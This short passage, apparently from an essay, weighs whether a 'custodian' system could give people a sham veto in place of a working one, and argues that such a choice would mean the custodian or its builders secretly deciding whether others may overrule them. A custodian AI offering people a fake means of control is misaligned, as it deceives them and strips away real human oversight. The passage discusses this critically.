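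A working veto could give people the same calm as a sham one without deceiving them, so there is a case for a sham only where a working veto is impossible or too dangerous. It might be too dangerous if frightened people could use it to cancel a vaccination programme or shut down the power grid. But the custodian or the people who built it would be making that judgment, and they would be deciding in secret whether everyone else could be trusted to overrule them.
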